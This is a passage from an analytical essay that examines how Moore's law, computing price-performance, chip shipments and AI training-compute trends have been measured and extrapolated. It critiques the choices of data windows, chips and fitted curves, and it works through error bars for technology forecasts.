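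The 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling of components every 18 months and said the industry would stay on that trend, but its near-term forecasts for microprocessors assumed a doubling every three years. Tuomi points out that over four decades, doubling every year rather than every three years produces a total about 100 million times larger.

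This history is sound, but it is only a limited objection to Kurzweil's curves. A chart with a specified quantity and growth rate can be right whatever Moore meant in 1965, and Tuomi accepts that any of the later versions of Moore's law might turn out to be true. The objection is stronger against the popular claim that Moore's law has "always held". If people can switch from the cheapest chips to the densest chips to the fastest computers as the evidence changes, at least one version is likely to fit.

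Tuomi also denied that Moore's forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 came true. Moore's evidence that year was a new memory chip with 16,384 bits. He plotted it at about 32,000 components but used 64,000 in his calculations. Intel sold the chip for only a few months. Denning (2017), in *Communications of the ACM*, said the forecast came true, and Mollick called it quite accurate.

Tuomi is correct on a strict count, but the forecast was close. It required ten doublings in ten years, from 2^6 components to 2^16. The chip represents eight doublings if each bit is one component, or nine if each bit is two, so the doubling time was 13 to 15 months instead of 12.

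### Which chips belong on the curve

Tuomi tested doubling times against Intel's transistor counts. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion by 2000, 35 times the actual count. Doubling every two years would have produced about 52 million, about a quarter too high.

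The test rules out the 18-month version, at least for transistor counts. It supports the two-year version fairly well, because growth from 2,250 to 42 million transistors is one doubling every 2.04 years. Kurzweil made the same point in his reply with a different starting chip, counting 13 doublings in the 26 years from the Intel 8080 to the Pentium 4. Tuomi's figure of 4,500 transistors for the 8080 gives slightly more than 13 doublings, so the two men essentially agreed about the long-run average.

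They disagreed about the path in between. Tuomi plotted every Intel processor up to the Pentium III and Celeron and fitted separate trends to three stretches of the data. He found doubling times of 22 months for the first decade, 33 months for the period after the 80386 appeared, and 54 months for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Kurzweil objected that only the best chip at each date should count.

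Kurzweil's rule is better for questions about the frontier. By the late 1990s Intel was selling many versions of each processor, including 18 of the Pentium II, and some were designed to be cheap or to save battery power. Adding a cheap chip to the range lowers a trend fitted through every product without reducing what the industry can build. Tuomi's middle period shows the effect. He says that transistor counts rose from 275,000 in 1988 to 1.4 million at the end of 1992. Those figures imply a doubling every 20 to 26 months, depending on the starting month in 1988, but his fitted trend for the period was a doubling every 33 months.

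Even so, the slow stretch he found was partly real. Kottke.org's *posts about Gordon Moore* include an animated chart that compares hundreds of processors from 1971 to 2019 with Moore's prediction. The processors fell behind in 1989 and did not catch up until Intel released a version of the Itanium 2 in 2002. A curve fitted only to the mid-1990s would have greatly underestimated later growth.

Another weakness of the best-chip rule, which Kurzweil did not address, is that many of the extra transistors go into memory. In June 1998 Intel introduced a 300 MHz Celeron with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later it introduced another with 19 million. The extra transistors were cache, fast memory that earlier machines had kept on separate chips. The count grew by a factor of two and a half with no change in clock speed, partly because components had moved from one chip to another.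 Tuomi attributes much of the rapid growth in transistor counts around 2000 to moving cache onto the processor.

### Dating the chips

A chip can also be dated in several ways. Memory chips with 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but Tuomi suggests, based on sales figures, that 1983 would be a better date for when they were cheapest to make. Intel announced its Itanium processor in 1994, planned to sell it from late 1997 and had it on the market in 2001. Tuomi complains that most charts of Moore's law come with no explanation of how the chips were dated, which makes it easy to shift points along the time axis until they fit a line.

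Moving one chip by seven years changes its position relative to a two-year doubling trend by a factor of 11. If a chart uses the same kind of date throughout, the slope should hardly change, because every point moves by a similar amount. Mixing kinds of date can distort the slope much more. Suppose two chips came out 20 years apart, and a chart dates the first by its peak sales, seven years after launch, and the second by its launch. The growth then seems to have taken 13 years, and the doubling time looks a third shorter than it was. Shipment series avoid this problem because every sale happens in a particular year.

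### How regular the growth has to be

Tuomi's remaining objection to the transistor curve was that growth had not been strictly exponential. When he fitted an exponential to Intel's figures, the curve overestimated the transistor count of the 1997 Pentium II by about 70% and underestimated that of the Pentium 4 by about 18%. At a doubling time of two years, these errors mean that the Pentium II came about a year and a half late and the Pentium 4 about seven months early, and few AI forecasts are precise enough for such differences to matter.

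Other researchers also doubt that a plain exponential is the right curve. *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* (2022) fits the density of transistors on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 with a two-phase S-shaped curve, in which growth comes in bursts. Density is a stricter measure than the count per chip, which also rises when manufacturers make bigger chips. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examines six long data series and argues that growth is faster than exponential. Tuomi is therefore right that the industry has no fixed doubling time. For forecasters, it is more useful to ask whether the past average rate persists, which can be tested against the years since 2002.

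Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) extends the processor series to 2021. It uses the highest transistor count for each year in data compiled by Karl Rupp, a selection rule close to Kurzweil's. Voronoi's *Moore's Law has held true for more than half a century*, also based on Rupp's data, gives an average doubling time of 2.03 years from 1971 to 2021. (Its printed count of 58.2 million transistors for 2021 must be an error for 58.2 billion, the number that yields 2.03 years.) Intel's figures up to 2000 gave 2.04 years. The long-run rate barely changed in the two decades after Tuomi called the law an increasingly misleading guide to the future, so this series supports Kurzweil's side of the dispute.

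### Prices and a conversion error

Tuomi also tested the claim that the cost of computing halves every 18 months by collecting studies that adjusted computer prices for quality. Most of those available by the early 1990s found that prices fell 20–30% a year. He converted these rates into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but the correct figures are 37 and 23 months.

He seems to have applied the formula for a rising quantity to a falling price, which treats a 20% price cut as if it let a dollar buy 20% more, when it lets a dollar buy 25% more. He made the same mistake elsewhere with a price that fell 32% a year, calculating that price-performance doubled in 30 months when it doubled in 22.

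The error grows with the speed of the decline, and it affects the estimates on which he based his conclusion:

| Quality-adjusted prices | Fall per year | Halving time according to Tuomi (months) | Correct halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 | 42 |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 | 20 |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 | 16 |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000, by another method | 17% | 53 | 45 |

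Tuomi concluded that the evidence did not support an 18-month halving time. With the arithmetic corrected, however, desktop prices in the late 1990s halved in less than 18 months. Memory chip prices fell 41% a year from 1974 to 1979 and 37% a year from 1980 to 1985, which correspond to halving times of 16 and 18 months. After 1986 the decline slowed to about 19% a year, or a halving every 39 months.

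Tuomi's more general point, that no single rate describes these prices, still holds after the correction. The decline in microprocessor prices ranged from 12% in 1988 to 66% in 1995. The last two rows of the table cover nearly the same years and the same kind of product, yet one method gives a halving time almost three times as long as the other. A forecaster extrapolating the price of computing has to choose a method, and that choice can change the forecast more than Tuomi's error does.

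### Unusual economic conditions

Tuomi argued that chips improved so fast because the semiconductor industry enjoyed special conditions, in which it could sell almost anything it learned to make. In the late 1960s, manufacturers could build more complex chips than they knew how to use. Calculators and memory chips solved that problem, because both sold in large numbers and cost little to design. The microprocessor then let chip makers sell one design to everybody and leave customers to find uses for it. Personal computers brought new demand in the 1980s, as did the web in the 1990s.

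The industry suffered when a new market was slow to appear. In 1983, customers told Intel they wanted three times as many chips as it thought it could make. Actual demand was about a third of what they had predicted. Prices collapsed, and Intel laid off a third of its workforce and closed about a dozen factories. Tuomi found that the speed ratings of Intel's processors, in instructions per second, stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982. He expected this self-feeding growth to end as computing became a larger part of the economy, because demand would begin to determine the rate of growth.

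Transistor counts on the best processors do not support his argument, at least up to 2021. But those counts depend mainly on what engineers can build. The number of transistors or bits that the industry ships also depends on demand, and his argument is stronger for those figures.

### What a count of shipments measures

The number of units an industry ships follows from two other quantities:

units shipped = revenue / average price per unit

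If a company earns $100 from chips at $2 each, it has sold 50 of them. The same holds for a whole industry and for transistors or bits, and it means that the growth rates combine in a simple way:

1 / doubling time of units = 1 / doubling time of revenue + 1 / halving time of price

Chip revenue grew by about 18% a year, doubling every 4.2 years, while the price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years. Together, these rates imply that the number of transistors shipped grew by 0.238 + 0.625, or 0.86, doublings a year, which is a doubling time of about 1.16 years. Kurzweil's figures for transistors shipped give a doubling time of 1.18 years.

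The match is closer than the data justify, since the revenue and price figures do not cover exactly the same years as the shipment figures. If revenue had grown by 13% a year, the result would have been 1.25 years, and at 25% it would have been 1.06 years. Revenue and price must also either both be adjusted for inflation or both be left unadjusted. Otherwise, inflation of 5% a year shifts the result by about a month. None of these changes alters the basic result, because the fall in price accounts for almost three-quarters of the growth and the expansion of the market for the rest.

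The shipment curve therefore restates the price curve with market growth added. Kurzweil lists both the price of a transistor and the number of bits shipped among his trends, and a reader could easily mistake them for two separate signs of accelerating technology. Agreement between them would show at most that the counting was probably sound, because the figures come from different firms. The source note to *Microprocessor Cost per Transistor Cycle*, another of his charts, credits average transistor prices to Intel and the research firm Dataquest, while the shipment figures came from In-Stat/MDR.

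The equation also shows how growth in shipments could slow without any change in technology. A price that halves every 1.6 years falls by 35% a year, so buyers have to take 82% more transistors each year for revenue to grow by 18%. If they took only enough to keep revenue constant, the doubling time of shipments would lengthen from 1.16 years to 1.6, even though transistor prices were still falling at the same rate.

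### Shipments after Kurzweil's charts end

Growth in the number of DRAM bits sold slowed from an average of 67% a year between 1995 and 2005 to 43% a year in the following decade. The consulting firm VLSI Research estimated that the industry made 2.5 × 10^20 transistors in 2014, about 250 times Kurzweil's figure for 2002. If transistor output had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have risen about 1,150-fold, to roughly 10^21.

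| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors shipped | 1968–2002 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Transistors shipped or made | 2002–2014 | 58% | 1.5 |
| DRAM bits shipped | 1995–2005 | 67% | 1.4 |
| DRAM bits shipped | 2005–2015 | 43% | 1.9 |
| Transistors on the largest processor | 1971–2021 | 41% | 2.0 |

The second row is only approximate, because it joins estimates from two firms that may have counted differently and compares transistors made with transistors sold. But for the old trend to have continued, VLSI Research would have had to miss more than three-quarters of the world's output. Even if it missed half, the doubling time since 2002 was still 1.3 years.

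DRAM growth slowed more. A forecaster who in 2005 extended Kurzweil's 1.1-year doubling time for another decade would have expected about 550 times as many bits by 2015, but DRAM shipments grew only about 36-fold, a factor of 15 less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kurzweil, because his chart covers memory in general and the DRAM figures leave out flash memory, where many devices came to store their data.

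A remark of Kurzweil's own points to slower growth too. He said that shipments in 2007 equaled all those from 1971 to 2005 put together. This sounds like a description of explosive growth, and it is possible to work out how explosive. Suppose shipments multiply by a constant *r* each year. The sum of all shipments up to and including 2005 is then very nearly *r* / (*r* – 1) times the shipments of 2005, while those of 2007 are *r*^2 times as large. Setting the two equal gives

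*r*^2 = *r* / (*r* – 1), so *r*(*r* – 1) = 1 and *r* = 1.618

Growth of 62% a year, a doubling time of 1.44 years, is enough to make the remark true. If shipments had doubled every year, 2007 shipments would have been twice the total through 2005. At Kurzweil's doubling time of 1.1 years, they would have been about 1.65 times that total. The remark fits the DRAM figures better than it fits his chart. After growing by 67% a year up to 2005, shipments would have needed to grow by 58% in each of the next two years for 2007 shipments to match the total through 2005.

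Comparing recent output with earlier totals is a poor way to judge whether a trend is holding, because the result looks impressive at almost any steady rate of growth. If output grows by only 10% a year, every eight-year period still produces more than all the years before it.

None of these shipment figures goes past 2015, so any estimate for today is an extrapolation, and small differences in growth rate compound quickly. Extending the old 1.18-year doubling time from 2002 to 2026 gives about 1.3 × 10^24 transistors a year. Extending the 2002–2014 pace gives about 6 × 10^22, one-twentieth as many, and the slowdown in DRAM suggests that even this could be too high. A forecast made today would do better to start from recent AI chip sales, which have been growing much faster than either trend.

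### Using shipments in an AI forecast

Total shipments can help forecasters estimate world supply, such as how many AI systems could run at once or how much computing the whole economy could devote to AI. To convert shipments into AI computing capacity, a forecaster needs to know what share of output goes into AI processors and how many FLOP/s each of them delivers, because a transistor in a memory chip or a car does no AI calculation. Chips also last several years, so the amount in use is larger than one year's shipments. If shipments grow 80% a year, cumulative shipments are only 2.25 times the latest year's total, but at 43% growth they are 3.3 times.

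World supply also limits how much computing power a single project can have. If a developer owns 1% of the world's AI computing power and increases its holdings fivefold a year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year. It would own the entire supply in less than seven years, so its growth has to slow before then, regardless of its past trend.

Below that ceiling, the shipment curve is a bad guide to what one project can buy. A developer with a fixed budget benefits from falling prices but not from the growth of the market. At the historical rates, transistor shipments grow a million-fold in about 24 years, while the number of transistors a fixed budget buys takes 32 years to grow as much. A forecaster who applies the first rate to a single project in effect assumes that its budget will grow as fast as the industry's revenue. At 18% a year, the budget would be 50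 times as large after 24 years. Some developers may well increase their spending that much, and leading AI companies have recently increased theirs far faster, but a forecast that relies on such growth ought to state it as an assumption about investors.

The curve is even less useful for predicting how capable an AI system will be. The industry could ship ten times as many transistors because people bought more phones, without anyone training a larger model. And if researchers found a method that needed a tenth of the compute, AI could advance a good deal in a year when shipments did not grow.

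## Choosing the start date, the end date and the fitted curve

Growth in memory shipments slowed after 2005, so a line fitted to the whole record is steeper than one fitted only to the years since 2005. Many long computing series have sped up or slowed down, and forecasters must choose which years to use and what kind of curve to fit. These choices can move a forecast by decades even when everyone accepts the data.

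### How the window sets the slope

AI Impacts estimated that computing per dollar grew tenfold about every four years from roughly 1990 to 2015. In data from about 2011 to 2017, the rate was tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Closing a million-fold gap requires six tenfold gains, which would take about 24 years at the older rate and 60 to 96 years at the newer one.

The slower rate comes from graphics processors (GPUs), which by then offered the cheapest computing. In *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, AI Impacts plotted their theoretical speed against launch price. It read the chart as showing that speed per dollar grew tenfold in somewhere between 10 and 16 years. As a check, it used archived price lists from the benchmarking site PassMark. The cheapest entries looked unreliable, so it followed the 95th percentile of the 50 most cost-effective GPUs. That measure doubled every 3.7 years,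 or grew tenfold every 12 years.

Growth did not slow within the 2011–2017 data, so any slowdown came between the two windows, when the hardware and the measure of speed also changed. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, doubted that the change of measure explained the difference. But she also noticed that many of the recent prices were much lower than the old trend predicted, the opposite of what a slowdown should produce. The conversion between measures may have been faulty, or prices may have fallen quickly in a period that the data missed.

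Later work on GPUs gave a rate between the two. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 models released from 2006 to 2021 and finds a doubling time of 2.46 years. Epoch AI left out earlier GPUs because they were not built for general-purpose computing and it could not verify their speeds. These are good reasons for choosing a start date because they do not depend on the resulting slope. One reader commented that the points before 2008 looked different from the rest, and estimated by eye that a fit to the later points would give a doubling time of more than four years.

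| Hardware | Window | Years per tenfold gain in computing per dollar | Years to close a million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various computers | About 1990–2015 | 4 | 24 |
| GPUs | About 2011–2017 | 10–16 | 60–96 |
| GPUs | 2006–2021 | 8.2 | 49 |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 5.8 | 35 |

### Kurzweil's clock-speed chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil drew an exponential trend line for processor clock speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that he took the 2001–2016 portion from a 2002 report from the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap. Clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, a year before the book came out, so about 12 of the 15 projected years came after the trend had ended.

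Processor clock speeds rose far less between 2001 and 2016 than they would have at the 2.7-year doubling time Kurzweil listed. At that rate, they would have increased about 47-fold, from 2 gigahertz to 94 gigahertz, for example.

The forecast failed because physical limits stopped the trend, and no choice of window before 2001 would have revealed that. But drawing the projection as part of the trend line made the record look 15 years longer than it was. A roadmap is also weak evidence that a trend will continue, because its purpose is to work out what engineers must do to keep the trend going.

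The stall had much less effect on forecasts that used computing per dollar. Chip makers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processor cores on one chip. In data that MIRI helped extend, instructions per second per dollar still grew about tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014, although growth seemed to slow toward the end.

### DRAM prices after 2010

The price of DRAM fell steadily for half a century. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses two sets of inflation-adjusted prices. The longer set, collected by the computer scientist John McCallum, covers 1957 to 2018. Its prices fell an average of 36% a year over the whole period, but only 15% a year from 2010 on. The other set, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, covers 1991 to 2019. Its prices fell an average of 33% a year over the whole period and 12% a year from 2010 on.

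A forecaster in 2010 who expected memory prices to keep falling 36% a year would have predicted that a dollar would buy about 36 times as much memory by 2018. Prices actually fell 15% a year, so a dollar bought less than four times as much. At that rate, a million-fold gain would take 85 years instead of 31.

The long-run average barely reflects this slowdown. If prices fell 36% a year over the full 61 years and 15% a year over the last eight, they must have fallen about 39% a year before 2010. Adding the eight slow years therefore lowers the average by only about three percentage points, or less than half a point a year.

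A forecaster who tracked the number of bits per chip would have had earlier reason to expect slower declines in memory prices, since cheaper memory depends largely on fitting more bits onto each chip. According to a computer architecture textbook that MIRI quotes, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of DRAM chips every three years for two decades. From 1998 they doubled it only every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 they doubled it just once. Prices even rose in 2026, when demand for memory surged.

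Growth in energy efficiency slowed too, though less sharply. AI Impacts reports that computing per watt doubled about every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but about every 2.5 years by 2015.

### OpenAI's "AI and compute"

A short window can also make growth look too fast. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The original version, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave 3.5 months. The 300,000-fold increase was from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

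Researchers who extended the data to mid-2021 found a doubling time of 6.2 months since 2012. At that rate, a million-fold gap closes in 10.3 years, compared with 5.6 years at OpenAI's rate.

Slower growth after 2018 cannot be the whole explanation. The 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 18.2 doublings, but the roughly 105 months from AlexNet to mid-2021 allow only 17 doublings at 6.2 months each. If both figures described the largest run to date, the record would have had to decrease after AlphaGo Zero, which is impossible.

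The systems must therefore carry different weights in the two trends. At a doubling every 6.2 months, compute would have grown about 900-fold in the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, rather than 300,000-fold. AlphaGo Zero probably used far more compute than was typical for its date, and as the last point on OpenAI's chart it had a large effect on the slope. OpenAI chose systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough information available to estimate it. This is a reasonable way to study the extremes, but one extreme system at the end of a six-year series can dominate the fitted trend.

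Some readers doubted early on that the trend could last. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that training runs growing at this rate would soon become too expensive. Others seem to have extended the trend without saying so. *60 years of AI compute Moore's law* (2019), a blog post that quotes Stanford's AI Index report, gives a 3.4-month doubling time and a net increase of about ten million-fold since 2012. That increase is 23.3 doublings, which would take 6.6 years at that rate, about the time from AlexNet to 2019. The figure looks like OpenAI's growth rate carried forward, rather than a measurement of a system that used 30 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

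### The century-long chart

The longest window in common use covers more than a hundred years. Moravec collected the speeds and prices of historical machines. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, from 1900 on. The investor Steve Jurvetson later added newer machines. The chart runs through five kinds of technology: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

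On a logarithmic scale, the data points curve upward instead of following a straight line. Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate is growing exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. In one fit of this kind, the doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years by 2023 and was still falling.

If that is right, forecasts based on short windows underestimate growth, because a recent window covers only the latest technology, perhaps as it begins to mature, and misses the next one. Over seven years, a doubling time of 0.93 years produces a gain of about 180-fold, compared with about sevenfold for Epoch AI's 2.46 years.

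But the newest points do not support the faster rate. In 2016, Nvidia's Titan X offered 11 trillion FLOP/s for $1,200. In 2023, AMD's RX 7600 offered 21.5 trillion for $270. People extending the chart considered both cards to be on Kurzweil's curve, but computing per dollar grew only about ninefold between them, or 11-fold after inflation, which is a doubling about every two years. Doubling every year would have produced a gain of more than 100-fold, though a gap of that size is easy to miss on a chart that covers so many factors of ten.

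### Testing for faster-than-exponential growth

Nagy and colleagues tested for acceleration statistically. Their six series cover data storage, data transmission and speed of computation, each with and without cost taken into account, and five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They fitted this curve:

*y* = [1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*)]^(1/*λ*)

Here *y* is performance, *t* is time, and *α*, *β* and *λ* are fitted constants. As *λ* approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If *λ* is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year. With *λ* = –0.1, it shrinks by about 0.07 years annually, so a doubling time of two years would reach zero in 29 years, when performance would become infinite.

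In all six series, *λ* was statistically significantly negative, so Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth. They did not treat the dates at which the curves become infinite as predictions, because the uncertainties were far too large. Infinite performance is also physically impossible, so growth would have to depart from the curves before those dates.

They also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a bent line, meaning exponential growth at one rate followed by exponential growth at another. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The bent line scored better than the shrinking-doubling-time curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than that curve in four. The differences were too small to show which curve was best, even though the curves diverge greatly when extended a few decades into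 the future.

This is strong evidence that growth was not steady over the whole period, but it does not show that growth will keep accelerating. A single change of pace in the mid-twentieth century would explain the data about as well. A forecaster who believes in such a change should use only the years after it, and would then expect roughly constant growth. Nagy and colleagues warn that all their fits describe the past and may predict the future poorly.

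### S-curves

The century-long chart can also be read as a series of S-curves, one for each technology. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then leveled off as it approached some limit, by which time another had started to improve. *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* applies this idea within a single technology, describing two bursts of growth in transistor density.

The usual S-curve, the logistic, obeys a simple rule:

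growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 – current level / ceiling)

When a logistic curve is at 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate is still 99% of the initial rate, so the data look exponential, although fewer than seven doublings remain. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which noise can easily hide. If the initial doubling time was two years, the series then takes just over six years to reach half its ceiling, where the growth rate is half the initial rate. A forecaster therefore cannot work out the ceiling from the early data and has to rely on engineering knowledge, such as how much heat a chip can give off.

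The physical limits on computation in general are too distant to help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a calculation by Seth Lloyd that a doubling every 18 months could not continue past 2250. Particular technologies reach their practical limits much sooner, as happened with clock speed.

Successive S-curves can sustain overall growth for a long time, but only if each successor arrives before the old technology levels off. The century-long chart shows five technologies that succeeded, but not how likely a sixth is to appear on time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A forecaster who expects a new technology to restore the faster rate should therefore name it and say when it might be ready. Without a candidate,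 the recent rate is the better starting point for a forecast of the next decade, with wide error bars in both directions.

### Which machines go on the chart

The choice of machines can change the slope as much as the choice of years. Epoch AI's GPU data give a different doubling time for each group of chips:

| GPUs included | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar (years) | 95% confidence interval (years) |
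|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2006–2021 | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| Common in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |

The chips that researchers used appear to have improved fastest. Epoch AI suspects that this partly reflects buying habits, because the researchers' older GPUs were middling value for money and their newer ones were among the best. A trend based only on those chips would partly reflect changes in what laboratories bought.

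The estimated trend also depends on the number format. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimates that a tenfold fall in price takes 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. Epoch AI distrusts the 5-year estimate because it is based on only nine data points.

"Huang's law" rests on several choices that make GPU progress look faster. It is named after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said that GPUs had improved 25-fold in five years, which is a doubling time of 1.08 years. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the law covers a narrow and recent set of Nvidia designs and mixes number formats from 16 bits down to 4. Across Epoch AI's whole sample, GPU speed measured consistently at 32 bits doubled every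 2.31 years.

Wikipedia has kept a list of systems that delivered a billion FLOP/s at the lowest cost, but AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* finds it unclear why these particular systems are on the list. AI Impacts calculated that prices fell tenfold about every four years using the March 2015 version, and very roughly every five years using the November 2017 version. Less than three extra years could not have changed a 54-year average that much, even if prices had stopped falling, so editors had probably revised the older entries.

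Many charts, including those of Nagy and colleagues, show only record-setting machines, partly because this rule can be used even when the data have gaps. But records come in steps, so a window that ends just after a new record gives a steeper slope than one that ends just before it. In late 2017, AI Impacts noted that the best value in GPUs had not improved for almost a year, but that such pauses were common throughout its data.

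### The weight of the newest point

The newest point has a double influence on a simple forecast, because it is the level from which the forecast starts and it also helps to determine the slope. Suppose a forecaster works with logarithms, takes the average yearly change over *m* years and extends it for *τ* years. The sum of all the yearly changes is just the last value minus the first, so the points in between cancel out, and the forecast is

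newest value + (*τ* / *m*) × (newest value – oldest value)

An error in the newest value changes the forecast by (1 + *τ*/*m*) times as much. With ten years of changes (*m* = 10) and a 20-year forecast (*τ* = 20), the multiplier is 3. Tripling an error on a logarithmic scale cubes the factor, so if the newest price is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast is wrong by a factor of eight.

A least-squares line, the usual way of fitting a trend, uses all the points, so it is less sensitive to an error in the newest one. With the same 11 yearly values, a twofold error in the newest would change the 20-year forecast by a factor of about 2.3. But forecasting from this line assumes that prices will return to it after any departure, and often they do not. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed hard drive factories and drive prices rose. Storage had been getting cheaper at an exponential rate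 for about 30 years, yet MIRI found that prices stayed comparatively flat after the floods. A forecaster who assumed a quick return to the old line would have been too optimistic.

### Calculating honest error bars

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a method that allows for lasting shocks of this kind. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by the technology's average rate (the drift) plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. The expected squared error of a forecast is

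*K*^2 × (*m* – 1) / (*m* – 3) × (*τ* + *τ*^2 / *m*)

Here *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost, *m* is the number of yearly changes in the data, and *τ* is the number of years ahead. The term *τ* reflects future shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The term *τ*^2 / *m* reflects the error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. The fraction in the middle corrects for having to estimate *K* and matters only for short records.

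For DRAM, Farmer and Lafond have 37 years of data, so *m* is 36. The drift is –0.45 a year, equivalent to a price fall of 36% a year, and *K* is 0.38. A 20-year forecast goes as follows:

1. The expected change in the logarithm is 20 × –0.45 = –9, so the central forecast is that a dollar will buy e^9, or about 8,100, times as much memory.
2. *τ* + *τ*^2 / *m* is 20 + 400/36, or 31.1.
3. A 95% range extends 2.03 × 0.38 × √31.1 = 4.3 on either side of –9. The 2.03 comes from Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in *K*.
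4. Since e^4.3 is about 74, the range runs from a 110-fold gain to a 600,000-fold gain.

Even this range is too narrow. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than the simple formula assumes. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a parameter *θ*, which is zero when each year's shock is independent of the last. They replace *τ* + *τ*^2 / *m* with

[–2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* – 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*^2) × (*τ* + *τ*^2 / *m*)] / (1 + *θ*^2)

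A *θ* of 0.63 best matched the actual errors in their data. For DRAM, this value raises the figure from 31.1 to 57.5 and widens the range to between 23-fold and 2.8 million-fold.

The slower fall in DRAM prices after 2010 is a useful test of these ranges. If prices fell 15% a year for 20 years, a dollar would buy 26 times as much memory, which is well outside the simple range and barely inside the wider one. At 12% a year, the rate in the other data set, it would buy only 13 times as much, which is outside both. The wider range is clearly the better choice, but it does not cover every plausible outcome.

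Discarding older data may give a more relevant slope, but it makes the forecast much less certain. With only six yearly changes and the same drift and *K*, the simple formula gives a range from a slight price rise to a 70 million-fold gain. The record of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 is about this short.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by forecasting from many past dates and comparing the results with known prices. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly price changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts. At the longest horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast. The errors shrank when they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, so using more history was better on average in their data.

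This evidence has limits for computing forecasts. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 other technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster in the past could not have known which trends would last, so the real risk of a trend stopping is probably higher than their tests suggest.

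Fitting the trend to cumulative production instead of time does not remove the uncertainty either. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from Moore's law, which here means a steady exponential fall in cost over time. In most cases, the two were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

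### A procedure for choosing dates

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster should write down which machines qualify, which price and number format to use, and why the record starts when it does. The forecaster should then fit the trend for many combinations of start and end dates, keeping every window long enough to include more than one generation of hardware.

The AI-chip trend since 2023 shows how much this can matter. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates growth of 49% a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI also publishes the quarterly figures behind this estimate. Fitting a least-squares line to the logarithms for each two-year window gives these results:

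| Window | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Years to close a million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023–Q4 2024 | 19% | 4.0 | 79 |
| Q2 2023–Q1 2025 | 38% | 2.2 | 43 |
| Q3 2023–Q2 2025 | 58% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Q4 2023–Q3 2025 | 76% | 1.2 | 24 |
| Q1 2024–Q4 2025 | 83% | 1.1 | 23 |

Moving both dates by one year cuts the wait from 79 years to 23. Three of the five growth rates fall outside the confidence interval, which describes only the uncertainty of one fit to one window. The results vary this much because value for money hardly improved until buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, and then it rose quickly. Two years is too short a window for hardware that improves in such large steps, and even the full three years contain only one of them.

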